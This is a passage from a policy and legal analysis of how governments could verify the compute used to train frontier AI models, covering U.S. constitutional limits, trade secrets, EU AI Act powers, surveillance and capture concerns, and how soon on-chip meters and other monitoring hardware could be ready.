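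If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company already has some of the records. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a telephone customer could not expect privacy in the numbers he dialed, because he had given them to the phone company. It had ruled the same way on bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, expects courts to treat usage logs and the amount of compute purchased the same way, since providers keep these records for ordinary business. She thinks weights and training data would remain protected, especially if the customer encrypts them.

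The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) strengthens the argument for protecting weights. Police looking for a bank robber had obtained up to two hours of phone location data from Google. The Court ruled that this was a search, even though Google held the data and the period was short. It compared the records to emails and documents that people store on a company's servers but reasonably consider their own. Weights on a rented machine fit that description well, unlike a bill for chip-hours. But the case was about a person's movements, and courts may give company data less protection.

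A continuous feed of chip data falls somewhere between a bill and a document. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that a city conducted a search when its electricity meters recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes instead of once a month. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city wasn't using the readings to prosecute anyone. A regulator that fines developers couldn't rely on that reason, although data centers have weaker privacy protection than homes.

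Lu warns that if a law makes cloud companies inspect their customers' work, a court could treat the companies as government agents, and their inspections would then have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. Requiring a company to report only what it already knows is safer. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) quotes an appeals court's explanation that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A provider that already used software to recognize training could therefore report the software's alerts. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials may then open the flagged files without a warrant if no employee of the provider has looked at them.

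### Junkyards, hotels and lobster boats

When a developer owns its chips, the regulator has to enter the building or require a meter on the developer's property. Officials may inspect some "closely regulated" businesses without a warrant. The Institute for Justice's *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* notes that the Supreme Court has applied this exception only to a few industries, such as liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. Under the junkyard case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), the government must have a substantial interest, the inspections must be necessary, and the rules must limit officials about as well as a warrant would.

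AI development probably doesn't qualify as a closely regulated industry today, since most of its regulation is only a year or two old. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even hotels don't qualify, and it struck down a rule that let police demand a hotel's guest register on the spot. According to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, a hotel that refused faced a $1,000 fine and its operator faced six months in jail. The Court ruled that hotels must be able to have a neutral decision maker review the demand before any penalty.

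A compute law could easily meet this requirement by giving developers a few days to challenge a request for a FLOP total. The delay would be more of a problem for surprise inspections of seals, but under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a judge can approve a routine inspection without any suspicion of a violation if officials chose the site under a neutral plan. Picking chips at random from a register would very likely count as a neutral plan.

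The closest precedent for a continuous feed comes from lobster fishing. Maine requires federally licensed lobster boats to carry a device that transmits their position whenever they are in the water. According to the Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the state conceded that this was a search, and the five lobstermen who sued conceded that their industry was closely regulated. The appeals court applied the *Burger* test and upheld the dismissal of the case in November 2025. One of the lobstermen, represented by the Pacific Legal Foundation, then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

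Shapiro and Burrus (2026), who support him, argue that it is unclear whether an exception for occasional inspections covers a device that reports once a minute. An AI developer could make the same argument from a stronger position, because it wouldn't have to concede that its industry is closely regulated. It could also argue, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce does in its brief in another inspection case, *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, that such a search must be connected to the government's interest. To enforce a threshold law, the state needs a total, and it has little use for most of the 144 million readings a day that 100,000 chips would produce by reporting every minute.

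Banking law provides the best precedent for collecting a training run's total compute. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report those above set amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto explains that the Act covered specific categories of transaction, served a clear law-enforcement purpose, and gave officials no direct access to the records without legal process. A duty to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and keep their logs has the same structure. A developer also couldn't refuse to report the total as self-incriminating, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination.

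### Is a FLOP total compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts if the requirement isn't too burdensome. Lu expects that a report stating that a run took place and how much compute it used would pass this test. A continuous feed would be just as factual but more burdensome.

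It is harder for the state to lawfully compel companies to report judgments than facts. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking. Lu points out that a provider would have to judge what a model might be able to do. Senator Becker's California bill could raise a similar problem, because a developer would have to decide whether a run counts as reducing risks or as research and development.

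The courts have recently made these cases less predictable. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to notices about abortion services because the topic was controversial. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes how companies now use that decision against many other disclosure laws. The paper covers xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law but applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test, under which a judge considers whether a law demands more than it needs to.

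An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the ruling could undo other AI transparency laws. Some free-speech advocates side with California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs to know more about how these systems are built.

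A requirement to report a FLOP total confidentially should be easier to defend than a requirement to publish a summary, because the developer reports a single number and no opinion. But confidentiality alone isn't a complete defense. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked a California rule that required online services to write reports on risks to children and give them to the state on request.

Lu also argues that forcing a cloud company to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech, since the company has publicly promised privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock a suspect's iPhone, but the FBI found another way into the phone before a court settled the matter. NVIDIA could try this argument against a duty to write metering firmware, but it looks weak there because courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code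 that only performs a function, and a counter expresses very little. The argument would be stronger against a duty to write firmware that let officials read a customer's weights.

### What would a leak give away?

Developers treat much of this information as trade secrets, and a regulator's files can leak. The damage depends on the reading:

| Reading | What a competitor could learn | What a thief could do with it |
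|---|---|---|
| Periodic total | The scale of the run | Very little |
| Continuous feed | Cluster size, start date, breakdowns, utilization and probable release date; with network traffic, clues to the architecture | Find out where the model is and when training ends |
| Hash of a snapshot | Whether it matches weights the competitor already has | Very little |
| Snapshot of all the weights | The architecture and the model's abilities | Run or sell the model |

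A competitor could not work out a model's size from the total training compute alone. A run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP could have trained a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens, or one with a trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens.

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, suggest limiting what chips collect to critical information, such as weight snapshots or whether a run passed a threshold. A snapshot discloses far more than the single fact of whether a run passed a threshold, because a full set of weights is the developer's product. If a regulator wants snapshots, it should collect only their hashes, as Shavit proposes.

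The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had given test data to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if the company had submitted it while the law promised confidentiality. Legislators who want to publish compute totals should therefore say so before developers submit them.

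Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that AB 2013 also covers models released before it was enacted, which could help xAI's claim. But the judge found that claim unlikely to succeed as xAI had presented it, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). SB 53 avoids much of the problem by letting developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

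Federal freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and an official who leaks a trade secret can go to prison. Neither rule prevents hacking, so an agency that stored live feeds from every leading developer would have to secure the data about as well as the developers do.

### The need for a statute

An American agency can require only what a statute allows. President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defense. President Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on whether the Act authorized it. A similar order would be legally riskier now. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for regulatory powers of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop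 deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

A statute that lets an agency collect "information about training" would probably support a request for a FLOP total, but it would be a poor basis for making developers install meters or hand over weights. A statute should specify which reading developers must provide, how often they must provide it, who may see it and when the agency must delete it.

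The European Commission already has much of this authority under the AI Act. Article 91 lets it request developers' technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission doesn't need a judge's approval, but each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model and request access to it, including source code.

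Article 78 then requires officials to protect trade secrets, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. A FLOP total fits these rules easily. A permanent feed would be hard to justify as strictly necessary, and being allowed to access a model for one evaluation doesn't permit officials to collect its weights regularly. Neither article mentions compulsory meters, so the EU would probably need new legislation to require them.

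### Three ways to reveal less

The regulator could limit collection to a signed yes or no on whether a run passed 10^26 FLOP, issued by the chips or, until such chips exist, by an auditor. It could not then correct the count, for example by deducting recomputation. Five related runs of 7 × 10^25 FLOP could also each be truthfully reported as a "no", though together they total 3.5 × 10^26.

A regulator can undo the privacy of yes-or-no answers by asking repeated questions. If it knows that a total lies between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, seven well-chosen questions narrow it to within about 4%. The law should therefore fix the thresholds in advance. For most developers, though, the exact total reveals so little that hiding it hardly seems worth the lost assurance.

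**Logs that stay with the developer.** The developer could keep the logs and send the regulator only a daily hash. When the regulator had a reason to open the logs, it would get a court order. This follows the banking model closely, but it is slow and works only if someone becomes suspicious first. In the earlier example of an unlicensed 100,000-chip run, an alert came on day 14 and the run passed the threshold on day 29. If the court order took three weeks, officials would first read the logs on day 35.

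A hash can't restore a log that the developer has lost, so the developer could deposit an encrypted copy with an outside organization and leave the key with a court.

The regulator's program could examine the full logs inside a protected environment, on a machine that uses confidential computing, and release only a pass or fail result. The regulator and the developer would both inspect the program beforehand. The result would depend on the accuracy of the logs and the security of the machine, so false logs would still pass. A fixed program also checks only what its designers thought of, whereas an auditor can ask further questions after noticing something odd.

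Lu acknowledges that monitoring compute is less useful to a regulator who receives less information. That is a good reason to keep detailed logs somewhere, but not to keep them all at the agency.

### Surveillance

The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson*, a brief in the lobster case, warns that any agency could copy Maine's continuous tracking without court oversight or an end date. Bernabei and colleagues raise the possibility of a national database of chip use, access and location, and ask who would oversee the people running it.

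Supporters can answer that a FLOP total describes a company's machines, not anyone's private life. By contrast, *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) describes the data that regulators have demanded from Uber and Airbnb as information about individuals. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to large-scale computing, which leaves out universities and hobbyists with a few chips.

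This answer works for totals but fails when a regulator checks a developer's claim that its chips were serving customers. The usage records behind that claim can include people's conversations with a chatbot. The regulator needs only the number of tokens processed each hour, so the law should bar it from collecting the conversations.

De Mello Barreto's further safeguards for monitoring chatbot users would also work here. They include deletion dates, a ban on using the data for other purposes, independent oversight boards and a right to sue. Limiting what data is collected is still safer than relying on promises about how it will be used. In *Chatrie*, the government had looked at only a short period, but the Court was troubled that officials could pick any period from an all-encompassing database.

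### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain control of the agency meant to supervise them. Large developers might welcome compute rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Bernabei and colleagues find it encouraging that leading labs have been willing to cooperate, and mention that OpenAI's chief executive called for an international agency. A smaller competitor could reasonably see both as warning signs of capture.

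The strength of this objection depends on the threshold. At $3 per chip-hour, renting H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million, so a $1 million audit adds around 0.5%. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, the same audit adds almost 5%. A rule that only one manufacturer's meter could satisfy would also tie every developer to that manufacturer. The law should instead specify what a meter must do and let any chip maker qualify.

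An official who could see every developer's live feed would know each company's release schedule, and might later work for one of those companies. Quarterly totals would give that official much less to pass on. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that it would be harder for one official to punish a company's rivals.

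## What would each kind of rule need, and how soon could it be ready?

A regulator could start one-time reporting with the chips and records developers already have. Recurring reports on compute use would work much better with signed operation counts, which no chip yet produces. Approval before training depends more on quick decisions and a check in the job scheduler than on new circuitry. The table lists the minimum each kind of rule would need, assuming the developer intends to comply.

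| Rule | Chip | Data center | Institutions | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time report above a threshold | Existing performance counters, plus a record of number formats | Job records and chip-hours, kept for several years | A precise counting rule, a sworn statement, a right to audit, customer identification by cloud companies, fines larger than the gain | A small understatement near the threshold; a false log that few people know about |
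| Recurring, independently checked report on compute use | A signed running total, read whenever a job starts or ends | A list of all the developer's chips; job records that state a purpose, with daily hashes | Clear categories, an auditor whom the developer doesn't choose, random checks of jobs | Work recorded under the wrong purpose |
| Approval before training | Signed proof of identity and, once available, signed daily totals; no license gate | A scheduler that asks for a license number; early alerts | A deadline for decisions, power to stop a run within days, penalties that include delay | A run that begins as an "experiment"; a fast run that passes the threshold before anyone reacts |

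### Why the lists differ

A one-time report has to be accurate only once per model, and its accuracy matters mainly near the threshold. An auditor can take months to compare the counters with the training code. There are also few models to check. Epoch AI expected about 30 models to have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, so auditing all of them at $1 million each would cost about $30 million. A secure meter would make a false log harder to produce, but a developer far above the threshold gains nothing by slightly understating its total.

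New chip features would help most with recurring reports like those in Senator Becker's bill, where small errors matter every month. Signed readings would establish how many operations each job took, leaving its purpose as the main thing to lie about. An auditor can test the stated purposes by sampling. If 1% of chip-hours are labeled with a false purpose, checking 25 random chip-hours a month has a 22% chance of finding one in a given month and a 95% chance over a year.

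Baker and colleagues describe a more automated check, the workload certificate. When loading a job, the developer declares whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. Security features in the hardware support this declaration. The certificate would help distinguish training from inference, but it wouldn't help distinguish between different purposes of training.

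A rule requiring approval before training is easier to enforce if the regulator reviews applications quickly. A developer that left 100,000 chips idle during a 30-day review would lose about $216 million at $3 per chip-hour. It would probably find other work for the chips, but each week of delay would still make starting early more tempting. Until chips can sign daily totals, the regulator can usually establish when a run began from job records, messages and an embedded evaluator.

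### Ansari's ratings

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on how close each is to being usable and how well it suits settings such as domestic regulation or a treaty. When a mechanism has several versions at different stages, the table shows the most advanced one.

| Readiness | Strong fit for domestic regulation | Weaker fit |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records; workload classification; suspending cloud accounts; administrative licensing | Site inspections; power monitoring; tracking chips through trade data; export controls; controls on chipmaking equipment |
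| Near-term | Customer identification | Software location tracking; attestation with commercial hardware; outside limits on cluster size |
| Needs research and development | Attestation of workloads | On-chip metering; proof of training; guarantee processors; off-switches; remote disabling |
| Speculative | None | Training that several parties must jointly authorize |

He concludes that provider records, customer identification, workload classification and access controls are enough for the reporting and licensing regimes of the EU AI Act and President Biden's 2023 order. Neither regime required approval before training or an independent measurement of compute, so his conclusion supports the first row of the earlier table much better than the second or third.

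Ansari counts workload attestation among the best-fitting domestic tools, which he describes as ready now or in the near term, but his readiness table puts it in research and development. That rating is partly based on outdated information about multi-GPU support. He also wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion, but Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June.

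The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the published literature, and he did not survey a panel of experts. Where his sources disagreed about readiness, he chose the more cautious rating. He notes that secret work at chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along.

### The case for building meters anyway

Four of the six mechanisms that Ansari considers a strong fit depend on a cloud company's records, classifier, identity checks and power to suspend an account. Ansari acknowledges that if a developer owns its chips, no separate company holds that evidence. Administrative licensing still applies, but it relies on what the developer writes in its application.

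An audit can make up for much of this, as long as the stakes stay moderate. Today, a developer that understates its compute mostly avoids paperwork and safety plans. If the regulator used the same number to decide whether the developer could train at all, or how much of its fleet it could use for research, the developer would gain far more from a false report. The regulator might then want evidence that doesn't pass through the developer's own software.

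O'Gara and colleagues argue that researchers should develop the tools now, before the need is obvious, because changes to AI hardware take a long time to reach the market. They would let governments decide later whether to use the tools. This seems sensible for meters, since an unread meter does little harm and would probably need much less circuitry than Petrie's security blocks.

Chip companies could reasonably worry that a government will find new uses for a meter once it exists. Ansari's concern is that laws that depend on unfinished technology can't be enforced and damage the regulator's credibility. He wants governments to fund the research first. A legislature could fund the research and still base its reporting law on existing records.

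### When could meters arrive?

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years of serious work to make on-chip mechanisms secure enough. Ansari cites the same researchers as estimating that it would take another four years for enough of the chips in use to have these mechanisms. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the first suitable chips would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2030 and become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

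Nearly three years after CNAS made its estimate, this work does not appear to be far along. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had built either of the two leading designs, the guarantee processor and the embedded off-switch, or tested them against physical attacks. But the estimate includes protection against much more determined attackers than a domestic company. CNAS suggests rolling out the mechanisms in stages, with firmware updates first, then tamper evidence, then stronger physical protection. A domestic regulator could stop after tamper evidence.

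Four years also looks long for metered chips to spread through a leading developer's fleet. If the developer keeps its fleet the same size and replaces each chip after three years, a third of its chips would have meters after one year and all of them after three. If it doubles its computing power every year and retires no chips, metered chips would supply half of that power after one year, 75% after two and 94% after four. Developers also tend to use their newest chips for their largest runs, so meters could cover most declared frontier training well before they covered most chips.

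Ansari warns that governments have only until about 2032 in a pessimistic case, or 2036 in an optimistic one, to require such mechanisms, because the mechanisms depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. This deadline matters more for treaties than for domestic law, since a country can set conditions for any chip its own companies use, whoever made it.

Congress has considered a shorter schedule in the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that was still under negotiation in November 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, one version would give the Commerce Department a year to study further protections, including workload verification and tamper prevention. The department could then require them on covered chips within two more years. The requirements would apply to exports, but a manufacturer could sell the same hardware in the United States.

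Industry statements about feasibility deserve some caution. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that NVIDIA representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could implement them. Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Tracking a chip's location is also easier than metering its computation.

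### What could firmware and add-on devices do sooner?

Several options would work with chips that are already in data centers, though only one is in commercial use:

| Option | State in late 2026 | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence | In use | A chip's identity, firmware and location |
| Firmware that signs a running total | Proposal | Operations performed by each chip |
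| Probe on a chip's power supply | Laboratory test on one chip | Training on a chip that should be idle or serving customers |
| Network taps | Published designs | Which data moved between machines |
| Spot checks by a trusted processor | Published protocol | Whether a run followed its declared procedure |

A firmware update would be the cheapest way to get signed totals. Petrie and colleagues recommend checking whether processors already inside AI hardware are secure enough to act as guarantee processors after an update. They suggest starting with the simplest claim about a training run, how many FLOP it used. But an update wouldn't make the chip any harder to open.

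Fleet Intelligence suggests that software can spread quickly once a manufacturer supports it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs about six months after its release. That is only about 0.5% of the world's advanced AI chips.

The most encouraging new experiment uses a current probe clamped around a chip's power supply. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of activity on one NVIDIA H200. The software was built from examples of the chip idling and serving a model, with no examples of training, and flagged anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When short bursts of training alternated with customer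 work, it detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds.

A regulator could use such probes to check the developer's claim in the earlier example that 80,000 chips were serving customers. If all of them were training a model instead, a probe on any one chip would show that. If only a tenth were, about 30 randomly placed probes would probably be enough. But the method would struggle to recognize when chips were generating practice answers for reinforcement learning.

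False alarms would be a nuisance. The software raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate 100 probes would raise about 270 a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. An inspector could ignore short alarms, since a large run lasts for weeks. The test model was also about 1/3,000 the size of a model with 500 billion weights.

The recordings of normal work that the software learns from are a more serious weakness. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the software completely missed one of the hidden runs and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise these recordings closely.

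Network taps copy the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes building them from existing parts. The taps would give the verifier only hashes, and the developer would keep the data itself. The verifier could later pick random samples to be examined in a sealed-off facility. He wants a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

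Those are goals for a working draft rather than a tested schedule. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect a comparable system of add-on hardware to take a few years of serious effort. Both proposals are meant for rival states that distrust each other's chips, so a domestic version could be simpler. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* places its taps where a data center connects to the outside world. Taps there could catch someone sending out the results of a secret run, but detecting the run itself would require more taps between the machines inside.

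### Chips without the new features

Older chips will remain a problem long after new ones have meters, because the threshold is a fixed number and old chips never become too slow to reach it. If only 1% of today's 20.2 million advanced AI chips were still working in ten years, and they were about as fast as H100s, they could complete seven runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The owners would pay far more for electricity than they would with newer chips, which should discourage most companies.

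Once enough metered chips are available, a regulator could require developers to use them for runs above the threshold. That would make declared totals more accurate, but it wouldn't reveal a secret run on older hardware. To detect one, the regulator would need to keep old chips on its register and use methods that don't depend on new security features. The basic readings in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier are available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016. A classifier trained on one type of data-center chip was usually more than 90% accurate on another, but the method still needs readings that the chips' owner can't forge.

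Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest measurements from outside the chip, but consider it an open question whether these can cover every case.

Another approach is to have a trusted processor spot-check the training. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the trusted processor repeats a small random selection of the training steps performed by an ordinary GPU. If the results differ by too much, it stops the run. Otherwise, it issues a certificate with the finished model. The trusted processor has to store the model's weights, which would take about a terabyte for a model with 500 billion weights. The method was designed to prove that training protected people's private data, and adapting it to the largest runs would take considerable work.

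For most old chips, chip-hours and job records are probably good enough. If an owner kept poor records, the regulator could assume high utilization when estimating the total. That would give owners a reason to keep better records without forcing them to scrap working hardware.

### Domestic companies that train abroad

A reporting duty can apply to the developer or the model instead of the chips. The EU's duties apply to models sold in Europe, wherever they were trained. Any country can also require its own companies to report training runs they do abroad, and can prosecute executives who swear to false totals.

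Supporting evidence is harder to get when a developer trains abroad. A foreign cloud company may have no duty to send its records to the developer's home regulator, whose inspectors can't enter the company's data centers without permission. The law could therefore allow developers to do large runs abroad only with providers that agree by contract to share usage records and admit an auditor. Signed totals would be especially useful for these runs because a regulator can check a signature remotely.

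Chip suppliers have influence abroad that a domestic regulator lacks. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, NVIDIA began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their chips are. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a similar condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want official partner status. NVIDIA wants to prevent smuggling, so the program checks where the chips are, not how much training they do. It could also report operation counts if NVIDIA wrote the firmware and its customers accepted it.

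Governments could also cooperate without a treaty. Ansari cites a suggestion to copy the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance. If two countries required the same records from cloud companies, each regulator could ask the other about a particular customer.

Approval before training is the easiest duty to escape by moving abroad, because the home regulator can't quickly stop a run in another country. The regulator could still block the resulting model's release at home. That would deter a developer that depends on domestic customers, but would do little about a model built only for use inside the company's foreign offices.
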